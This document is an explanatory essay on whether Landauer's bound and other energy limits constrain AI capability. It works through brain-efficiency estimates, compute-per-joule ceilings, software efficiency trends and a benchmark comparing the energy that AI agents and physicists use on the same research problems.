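Cannell estimates the power used by the brain's wiring by multiplying the total length of its nerve fibres by an average of 10 bits a second and by the energy needed to send one bit one nanometre. He gets about 1 watt, which implies roughly a million kilometres of fibre. The synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. The combined estimate is within a factor of ten of the 10 watts he takes as the brain's total power.

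He estimates that single-electron transistors could do a GPU's switching on about 1 watt, whereas the real transistors use about 100. Each transistor would also need about ten short segments of wire, which cuts the gap from a factor of 100 to about 10.

His figure of about two errors a month for a GPU built from such transistors looks wrong. At 1 eV per switch, 1 watt powers 6 × 10¹⁸ switches a second, and e^(−E/kT) gives one failure in 6 × 10¹⁶ switches, or about 100 errors a second. Getting down to two a month takes about 1.5 eV. His conclusion still holds, because the error rate is so sensitive to the energy barrier that correcting even this huge mistake raises the energy needed by only half.

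Cannell also offers a weaker shortcut in the essay. He argues that a GPU and a brain have similar throughput but the brain uses 30 times less energy, so if GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limit, brains must be close to it too. But if both face the same limit and the GPU uses only 10 times the minimum energy, the brain uses a third of the minimum, which is impossible. If they face different limits, we can't infer the brain's distance from its limit from the GPU's distance from its own.

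The estimates are a good guide to ordinary electronics. Cannell calculated that fetching the weights of a brain-sized network from memory chips 3 centimetres away would take 3 kilojoules each time, or 3 picojoules per bit. Olgun and colleagues later measured 6.9 picojoules per bit on the H200. In Epoch AI's model, which was built quite differently, conventional chips could improve on the H100 by a factor of 50 to 1,000, which overlaps with Cannell's range.

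### The missing qualifier

Cannell's general answer to his critics was that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. His essay does include the phrase "non-exotic, irreversible computers" in a parenthesis near the start. He thinks reversible computers may never be practical at room temperature, because they accumulate noise that an ordinary computer erases at every step.

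Cannell did not always include the qualifier. One commenter complained that he kept writing that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits for computation, when he had argued that nobody could do much better without reversible computing, which sounds far less impressive. Cannell replied, "I think that's fair", and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell and his critics still disagreed about whether the narrower claim was enough. The critics argued that an AI able to invent new technology might well invent better hardware, so a limit on today's designs is weak evidence of where its improvement would stop. Cannell said he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI only slightly smarter than people rewrites its own software on ordinary GPUs and improves by many orders of magnitude very quickly. A bound on the energy per operation doesn't rule out that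 scenario either, since better software needs fewer operations.

Byrnes thought energy use was irrelevant. He wrote in the prize thread that if an AI as capable as a person drew 1,000 times the power of a brain, its electricity would still cost much less than the local minimum wage. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough to run at most 250 million such AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That constraint is real, but it comes from the size of the power supply and would ease if people built more power stations.

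Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired Cannell's essay but could not judge the physics, had offered the prize to anyone who checked it seriously. He promised to reward entries for moving the debate forward, not for being right. In July 2023 he awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the claim on a real cable. Cannell himself put up part of the money. In the announcement, Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

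### Reliability and time-symmetric control

Reliability can raise the minimum energy well above kT ln 2 when a machine's control sequence is symmetric in time, meaning that it looks the same when played backwards. The clock signal that drives a processor, a regular square wave, is one example. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* proves that under symmetric control, the energy that most operations must dissipate grows with the logarithm of their reliability.

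One way to erase a bit is to tilt the trough to the left, lower the hump, raise it again and remove the tilt. This sequence is the same when run backwards. If the particle starts on the right, the tilt lifts it while the hump still holds it there. When the hump comes down, the particle falls to the left, and the energy it gained turns to heat.

A gentle tilt would waste less, but it would also let the particle end up on the wrong side more often. With an energy difference E between the two sides, the chance of that is about e^(−E/kT), so an error rate of ε requires E = kT ln(1/ε). A random bit starts on the wrong side half the time, which makes the average work at least about

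½ kT ln(1/ε).

Going more slowly doesn't help. The exact expression, (½ − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) × kT, matches the one Freitas and colleagues found for an abruptly switched channel.

Changing the order of the steps can bring erasure closer to Landauer's bound. Jun and colleagues lowered the hump before they tilted the trough, so their bead could move freely as the tilt increased instead of being held high and then dropped. That sequence is not symmetric in time, so Landauer's bound is the only minimum that applies to it. Landauer's own 1961 procedure was symmetric, so it could never have reached his bound.

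*Refining Landauer's Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) checked the result by simulating a particle in a trough under 735 symmetric procedures, each run 100,000 times. None beat the new minimum, and many came close to it.

They also applied it to computer memory, giving an error rate of about 10⁻²² per write and a minimum of 66 kT. The 66 kT figure doesn't follow from that error rate. The natural logarithm of 10²² is 51, and for a random bit the average is half that, about 25 kT.

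The error rate is doubtful too. It comes from a count of 4,000 correctable errors a year in a 128-megabyte module, which gives 10⁻²² only if the computer writes every bit more than a billion times a second. If it rewrites each bit only when it refreshes the memory, every 32 milliseconds, the rate is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The minimum depends on the logarithm of the rate, so an error of seven orders of magnitude in the rate changes the minimum by only a third.

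| Error rate per operation | Minimum when the bit has to change | Average for a random bit | Average in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ (memory, written at each refresh) | 33 kT | 17 kT | 0.43 |
| 10⁻²² (memory, as published) | 51 kT | 25 kT | 0.65 |
| 10⁻²⁶ (processor logic) | 60 kT | 30 kT | 0.77 |

The last row uses an estimate from *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* for logic circuits running at 3 GHz.

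These figures are close to Cannell's 1 eV and support his first step better than he did. A chip driven by a symmetric clock needs tens of kT for each bit it erases. DaemonicSigil's claim that a machine has to dissipate only kT ln 2, no matter how reliable the machine is, holds only if its controls can be asymmetric.

The paper only partly answers whether asymmetric signals can be produced without dissipating extra energy. Parts with inertia can supply these signals with little dissipation, but in many tiny devices, and in living cells, friction overwhelms inertia.

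The theorem doesn't support the tile model, because it sets a minimum for each operation, not for each nanometre. It also exempts any operation that undoes itself when repeated, such as a NOT gate or leaving a bit alone. In reversible computing, a multiply-accumulate loses no information, but doing it twice gives c + 2ab rather than c, so it isn't exempt if a machine does it as a single step. A designer could instead build it from Toffoli gates, which undo themselves and so are exempt.

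### A brain at 1.26 times the limit

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain even closer to the limit than Cannell does. From a model of how groups of nerve cells store information, they estimate that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They assume that each FLOP uses 64-bit numbers and erases 128 bits, and they multiply by kT ln 2 at body temperature, 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules:

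6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ = 2.37 watts.

They attribute about 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts to computing and communication. Dividing 3 by 2.37 gives their headline result, that the brain runs at 1.26 times Landauer's limit (1.27, with normal rounding) and is 79% efficient.

The 3 watts rests on experimental data. The rest comes from assumptions, and the FLOP/s figure is the more surprising of them, because Ma and Guo derive it from the brain's storage capacity:

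FLOP/s = storage in bits ÷ (3 × 64 × τ).

The 3 stands for two inputs and one output, and τ is the period of the brain's activity, which their numbers imply is about 50 milliseconds. If we put this into the power calculation, the 64 cancels out, and what is left is

minimum power = ⅔ × storage in bits ÷ τ × kT ln 2.

So the calculation assumes that the brain erases the equivalent of two thirds of everything it can store, twenty times a second.

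Ma and Guo put the brain's storage capacity at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, over 7,000 times the highest earlier estimate they cite. The figure is so large partly because they assume the brain can use the timing of a signal down to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they describe as the physical limit. At that resolution, the timing of a nerve cell's firing within one millisecond carries 134 bits. At one picosecond, the coarse end of the range they suggest for real cells, it would carry 30. They also assume that the cells form nested groups whose combined states multiply the capacity. Their own conservative estimate, which leaves out the nesting, is about 900 times lower.

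| Assumed FLOP/s | Bits erased per FLOP | Minimum power (watts) | 3 watts ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 192 (inputs and output) | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 128 (as published) | 2.37 | 1.27 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 64 (inputs minus output) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.72 × 10¹⁸ (their other method) | 128 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| 6.9 × 10¹⁵ (their conservative storage) | 128 | 0.0026 | 1,150 |
| 10¹⁶ (Sharma's figure for a brain) | 10 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

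The top row uses the three numbers per FLOP that appear in their own formula for FLOP/s, which implies that the brain violates the second law of thermodynamics. The bottom row uses the 10 bits per FLOP that Forethought assumed for 8-bit arithmetic, which puts the brain four orders of magnitude above the limit. The distance from the limit depends on the inputs chosen, and a result near 1 is only one possibility.

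Ma and Guo treat the closeness as support for their estimates of storage and computing power. But a minimum power below 3 watts shows only that their estimates are compatible with Landauer's bound, as any smaller estimates would be.

The result is even harder to believe because a cell is under time-symmetric control, meaning that it runs on a steady chemical supply that is the same forwards and backwards in time. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* concludes that biochemical systems in such a steady state can never reach Landauer's bound. If the formula for erasing a random bit is a fair guide, 1.27 times kT ln 2 per erasure is enough only if about one erasure in ten fails, which would leave about six wrong bits in a 64-bit number.

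## From operations per joule to a limit on intelligence

Even a correct ceiling on FLOP/J only limits how many operations a machine can perform with a given amount of energy. Deriving a limit on what AI can do also requires an upper bound on the ability each operation can yield, which Landauer's bound doesn't provide. Writers who claim an energy limit on intelligence therefore add an assumption, for example that a machine has to reproduce the brain's workings in detail, or that intelligence is proportional to the number of bits erased.

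### Estimating what a brain needs

The bound does have a defensible use here. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the human brain's performance. One of his four approaches, the "limit method", starts from the brain's power. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most

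20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If the brain erases at least one bit for each piece of work that a FLOP could replace, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match it. Assuming more erasures per FLOP lowers this figure to about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at roughly 500 bits, the number Carlsmith gives for an 8-bit multiplication in current circuits.

The assumption of one erasure per FLOP doesn't follow from Landauer's bound, as Carlsmith explains with an analogy. Suppose each brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, we can't infer from the mortar how many bricks a replacement would need. Similarly, the brain might do work that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to reproduce. For example, factoring the product of two primes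 loses no information, because the product determines the primes, but it takes a computer many FLOP.

Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's hardware more persuasive. One electrical spike in a cortical nerve cell dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. A molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 kT, so at most 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second can supply the brain's 20 watts. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This calculation doesn't use kT ln 2, and Carlsmith notes that an argument of this kind gives no reason to single out that amount of energy.

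He also asked four specialists in physics and computing about the limit method. All four accepted it as a way to cap the brain's erasures, at about 10²² a second, but they disagreed about the step from erasures to FLOP/s.

The firmest support came from Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, who thinks it very unlikely that replacing the work behind one erasure takes more than one FLOP (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, 2020). Human programmers use irreversible steps all the time, and the brain has to discard most of what the senses deliver. When a rock flies towards someone's head, for example, the brain reduces the trillions of photons bouncing off it to a decision to dodge left or right. Riedel's support holds only if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead.

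Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, also expected about one erasure per operation, but found the bound almost too loose to be relevant. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) compares the bound to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Kaplan still thought the bound was a helpful reply to people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a detailed biophysical simulation.

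In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert considered the method a legitimate first rough estimate but expected its figure to be much too high. He noted that the brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, while its total entropy hardly changes. Landauer's bound applies to the entropy drop in each step of a calculation, so adding up the steps correctly would be a large research project.

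Michael Frank accepted the cap on erasures but was reluctant to turn it into a compute requirement, because little is known about which brain processes matter for thought. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he said that some slow chemical reactions might contribute to thinking while dissipating less than kT per step. There is no good evidence for or against this. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model could leave such reactions out.

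Carlsmith draws on all four of his methods to conclude that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

### Enough for a brain is not a maximum for AI

Carlsmith's 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is an upper bound on the compute that AI needs, whereas a compute ceiling is an upper bound on the compute that AI can have. The calculations look similar because both divide a power by kT ln 2, but their results have opposite implications. A lower value for Carlsmith's bound would mean that human-level AI is easier to build, while a lower ceiling would mean that AI has less room to grow.

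One way to confuse them is to read the limit method as a requirement. Reaching 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would take about seven million H100s, while Carlsmith's best guess would take one. (It would take more than one in practice, because arithmetic isn't the only constraint. By his rough comparison, storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, an older NVIDIA chip.)

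The other way to misread the figure is to treat it as a maximum. It describes the brain, which runs on 20 watts, and a data centre can draw millions of times more power. Nor does it limit what better methods could achieve on 20 watts. Carlsmith points out that none of his figures estimates the minimum compute needed, because the most efficient way to perform a task may be nothing like the brain's.

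### What a gigawatt could run

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound limits a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, to 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures a second. If each FLOP erases 10 bits, the limit is 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives the equivalent of 35 trillion brains, more than 4,000 for every person alive. Each would run on 29 microwatts.

The table repeats the calculation for less generous assumptions about the hardware. Its last column replaces Carlsmith's best guess with 10²¹ FLOP/s, the level he thinks a brain is unlikely to exceed.

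| Hardware | FLOP/J | FLOP/s from one gigawatt | Brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brains at 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, 10 bits per FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 35 trillion | 35 million |
| Landauer's bound, 500 bits per FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 700 billion | 700,000 |
| Epoch AI's CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 billion | 4,700 |
| Chips of 2026, 4-bit peak | 10¹³ | 10²² | 10 million | 10 |

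A gigawatt could also power 50 million real brains at 20 watts each. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the arithmetic circuits of current chips are already within a factor of five of the brain's efficiency, but if the pessimistic figure is right, they are five million times less efficient. Uncertainty about the brain changes the answer by a factor of a million, while the choice between 10 and 500 bits per FLOP changes it by a factor of 50.

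A ceiling of 35 trillion brains doesn't rule out anything that people hope or fear AI will do, and it doesn't show what that many brains could achieve. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats an AI system's capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all) separately from its efficiency (how much it gets done per unit of compute). Landauer's bound could limit only efficiency, and only through the number of operations.

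### Simulated brains and the power grid

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer technology. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one human brain | 12 watts | Physiology |
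| Brain's energy efficiency relative to computers | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A computer simulation of brain tissue |
| Number of brains to match | 8 billion, or 1 | World population, or a single person |
| Margin of superiority | 3 | Ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size |

The power needed to match all of humanity comes to 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. For one person, it is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times US generating capacity.

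Nearly all of this comes from the second factor, which rests on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scale that power up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain and get 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time.

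The derivation contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the calculation uses 900 million. Correcting this lowers both final figures by a factor of four, though the smaller one is still 200 times US generating capacity.

The larger problem is that the calculation never uses kT ln 2. Stiefel and Coggan write that the basic thermodynamics of computation makes an AI takeover highly unlikely, but their figure comes from one program on one computer. That computer performed 5.4 billion FLOP per joule. Frontier, a supercomputer they also mention, performs 80 billion, so running the simulation there could cut the energy by a factor of 15.

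Landauer's bound would allow far greater savings. Scaling the simulation up to a human brain in real time would take about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s. At 10 erased bits per FLOP, the minimum power is 12 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan's method, with the arithmetic corrected, gives 8 × 10¹³ watts, nearly seven billion times as much.

The bound also gives a reason to doubt that so much arithmetic is necessary. The simulation uses 60 times as many FLOP/s as the limit method's highest figure for a brain. If a brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP's worth of useful work, most of the simulation's arithmetic must go to details that don't matter for thinking. Kaplan saw this as the use of the limit method.

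Stiefel and Coggan assume away methods that need less computation. They hold that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing computations of similar complexity, and they refuse to count "shortcuts" through clever programming. They allow that a simplified model of the brain might save a factor of 1,000, which would not be enough. Yet they define a superintelligence by what it can do, as any artificial system that is much more intelligent than people and can solve problems they can't. A machine could meet that definition without resembling a brain.

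AI has since made progress on such problems without a dedicated power grid. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists important open mathematics problems that AI agents have solved, including Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that they had already set aside successes in limited domains, and that the highest human abilities include agency and adapting to the unfamiliar. That is a fair point about how much a mathematical proof demonstrates, but it reduces their energy estimate to a limit on copying brains, which is much less than they set out to show. They don't consider superintelligence impossible in principle, and suggest that computers made of organic molecules might achieve it.

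### Superintelligence as perpetual motion

In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, asks readers to imagine the car industry of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel. He suggests that investment in superintelligence is the modern equivalent. The second law of thermodynamics forbids such a car, and Lawrence hopes to find a similar law for intelligence.

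Lawrence's inspiration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to lower entropy without doing work. One resolution is that the demon has to erase its records of the molecules, which releases heat. This suggests to him that decisions and entropy are connected. He has begun to work out the connection in an abstract model, the "inaccessible game", in which a system cut off from outside observers evolves by increasing its entropy. The model yields a relation between energy and information that he considers equivalent to Landauer's.

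Lawrence doesn't derive a limit on intelligence from this, and writes that the work is still far from its goal. Until it reaches that goal, the comparison with perpetual motion is only a loose analogy. A car that runs without fuel would break the second law at any speed, but an AI system could outperform people while drawing a gigawatt and releasing its waste heat into a river without violating any law of physics. Brains show that human intelligence is possible on 20 watts, and nothing in thermodynamics implies that human intelligence is the highest possible.

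A footnote narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity". If that means intelligence that grows without limit on a finite supply of energy, the comparison is better, because a machine that erases bits at every step can take only a finite number of steps per joule. But this limit still allows machines far more capable than humans, and an investor in superintelligence doesn't need it to be unlimited.

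### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to supply the missing step with a formula. Perrier gives a system a score between 0 and 1 on each of a list of tasks, weights the scores by difficulty, and adds them up to get its intelligence, I. The system performs N irreversible bit operations, so it needs at least N × kT ln 2 of energy. The step from energy to intelligence is

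I ≤ αN.

Here α is the "algorithmic yield", the most intelligence that a system can get from one irreversible operation. Combining the two inequalities gives a minimum for the power needed per unit of intelligence:

power ÷ I ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (ατ),

where τ is the running time and F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the minimum.

The limit is proportional to α, so doubling α doubles the intelligence a joule can support. Perrier assumes that such a constant exists and doesn't derive it. Perrier links intelligence to irreversible operations on the grounds that planning involves comparing possible futures, and that merging them or overwriting memory can't be undone. Perrier lists the assumption among the paper's limitations and says it is unclear how far it holds.

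The choice of tasks and weights sets the units of α, and the program determines its value in those units. If α describes one particular program, a better program has a higher α, so the formula sets no maximum. Perrier comes close to this conclusion, noting that once the hardware is as efficient as possible, further gains can come only from raising α.

If α is instead supposed to hold for every possible program, no finite value works. If the tasks are all multiplications, for example, a machine that keeps its inputs gets a perfect score with N = 0, so I ≤ αN is false for every finite α. A defender could reply that real intelligence, unlike multiplication, requires erasing some information. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument that also shows how much must be erased.

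Perrier also states a limit on intelligence per watt that depends on the probability of a change in the system's state and on how much information it would take to recover the old state from the new one. The proof relies on I being at most α times the number of irreversible bits, and on power being at least kT ln 2 ÷ τ times that number. Dividing the first bound by the second cancels the number of bits and leaves ατ ÷ (kT ln 2), which is the earlier result. The published formula leaves out α and keeps the probabilities, so it doesn't follow from the proof.

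### How software changes what a joule buys

Measurements of AI systems show that programmers keep raising capability per operation, so it is not a physical constant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure from what it cost to run various language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To remove the part due to competition between sellers, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so sellers have little room for a mark-up. To remove the part due to cheaper hardware, they divided by the fall in hardware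 prices. This left about a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured energy directly for models small enough to run outside data centres. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models contributed a factor of about 3, equivalent to about 2.3 a year, and better chips contributed a factor of 5.9.

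If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, it falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. In that time kT ln 2 stays the same, and so does any compute ceiling based on it. The trend can't continue forever, because every task takes some minimum number of operations, which depends on the task and the possible algorithms. Carlsmith described estimating this minimum for human-level performance as a further, difficult investigation and did not attempt it.

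Treating the yearly rate of software progress as another constant would be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. It estimates a total improvement of about 3,360-fold, but the improvement could be as small as 20-fold for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Software progress may therefore slow if an energy shortage stops models from growing.

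People who think hardware is near its limit can still accept that software matters more. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell wrote that AI was limited by algorithmic knowledge. He thought someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1,000 GPUs, at roughly a kilowatt each.

### The electricity behind a day of physics

A test from October 2026 allows a rough comparison of the energy that people and AI systems use for the same work. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. One involves finding a property of a four-dimensional black hole, after a published paper had covered the five-dimensional case. Someone who worked on that paper took about a day to adapt the calculation.

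They then gave the problems to five AI agents without hints. In the main test, the agents could search the web and write programs.

| Agent | Problems solved (of 50) | Tokens per problem | Price per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.75 million | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12 million | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 21 million | $0.75 |
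| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19 million | $6.23 |

The agent that solved the most problems also used the fewest tokens. Tokens aren't a fair measure of work across models of different sizes, and most of these tokens were text the agent had already processed and only had to look up again. Prices include profit as well as costs. Even so, neither column supports the idea that a system's ability is proportional to the number of operations it performs.

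Chandra and colleagues didn't measure electricity use, but the price gives a rough maximum. If the whole $2.33 for an Astra problem went on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low price even for industry, it would buy 47 kilowatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, so the problem took at most about 97 days of a brain's energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the maximum is half that. The maximum would be too low only if OpenAI sold the service for less than its electricity bill.

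The true figure is probably much lower, because most of the price covers costs other than electricity. In Epoch AI's example of an H100, five years of electricity at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs a tenth as much as the chip. Another approach is to take Litowitz and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 joules per token for present systems and apply it to every token, including those the agent only looked up again.

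| Assumption | Electricity per problem (kilowatt-hours) | Days of a brain's energy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole price buys electricity at 5 cents | 47 | 97 |
| One eleventh of the price buys electricity at 10 cents | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Every token takes 1.8 joules | 0.37 | 0.8 |

The last row could be too low, since a frontier model may use more energy per token than the average system. None of the rows includes the energy used to train the model, which is spread over all its users. The brain's 0.48 kilowatt-hours also leaves out energy, such as that used by the rest of the physicist's body and during a couple of decades of education.

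The comparison is rough but precise enough to test Stiefel and Coggan's method, which puts eight hours of one person's thinking at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ joules. The highest estimate in the table is 1.7 × 10⁸ joules, about 13 billion times less.

The test covers only part of what physicists do and includes only one run per agent. The problems call for known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem is too hard and at judging which problems are interesting. A shortage of energy doesn't explain these weaknesses, because the agents had no limit on tokens or spending, only on time. The one problem that Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, required bending the terms of the question.

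### Where energy does hold AI back

Energy already limits AI, but for reasons unrelated to Landauer's bound. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that securing enough electricity for new data centres is increasingly difficult. As a result, chip designers now value performance per watt more than performance per dollar of total cost.

Better software hasn't reduced the energy used at the frontier either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score fell, but the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold each year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

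The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If chips double in efficiency every 2.7 years, sustaining that growth requires almost four times as much energy each year. If a training run draws one gigawatt today, its successors would need all 1.2 terawatts of US generating capacity in about five years, unless developers let the runs take longer or use lower-precision numbers. Growth in compute will almost certainly slow before then, when chips will still be using millions of times kT ln 2 per FLOP.

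How much such a slowdown would matter depends on whether software can keep improving without more hardware. Tadepalli modelled AI systems that do AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In the model, progress speeds up indefinitely only if two conditions hold. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and each round of research has to make AI efficient enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Recent data suggest that the first condition probably holds and that the second is close to the borderline.

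In Tadepalli's simulations, progress sped up in this way 49% of the time. The biggest unknown was how fast software efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress never sped up this way in the fifth of simulations with the slowest software improvement, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed to train new systems and run experiments, so a shortage of electricity could still slow research in ways these figures don't capture.
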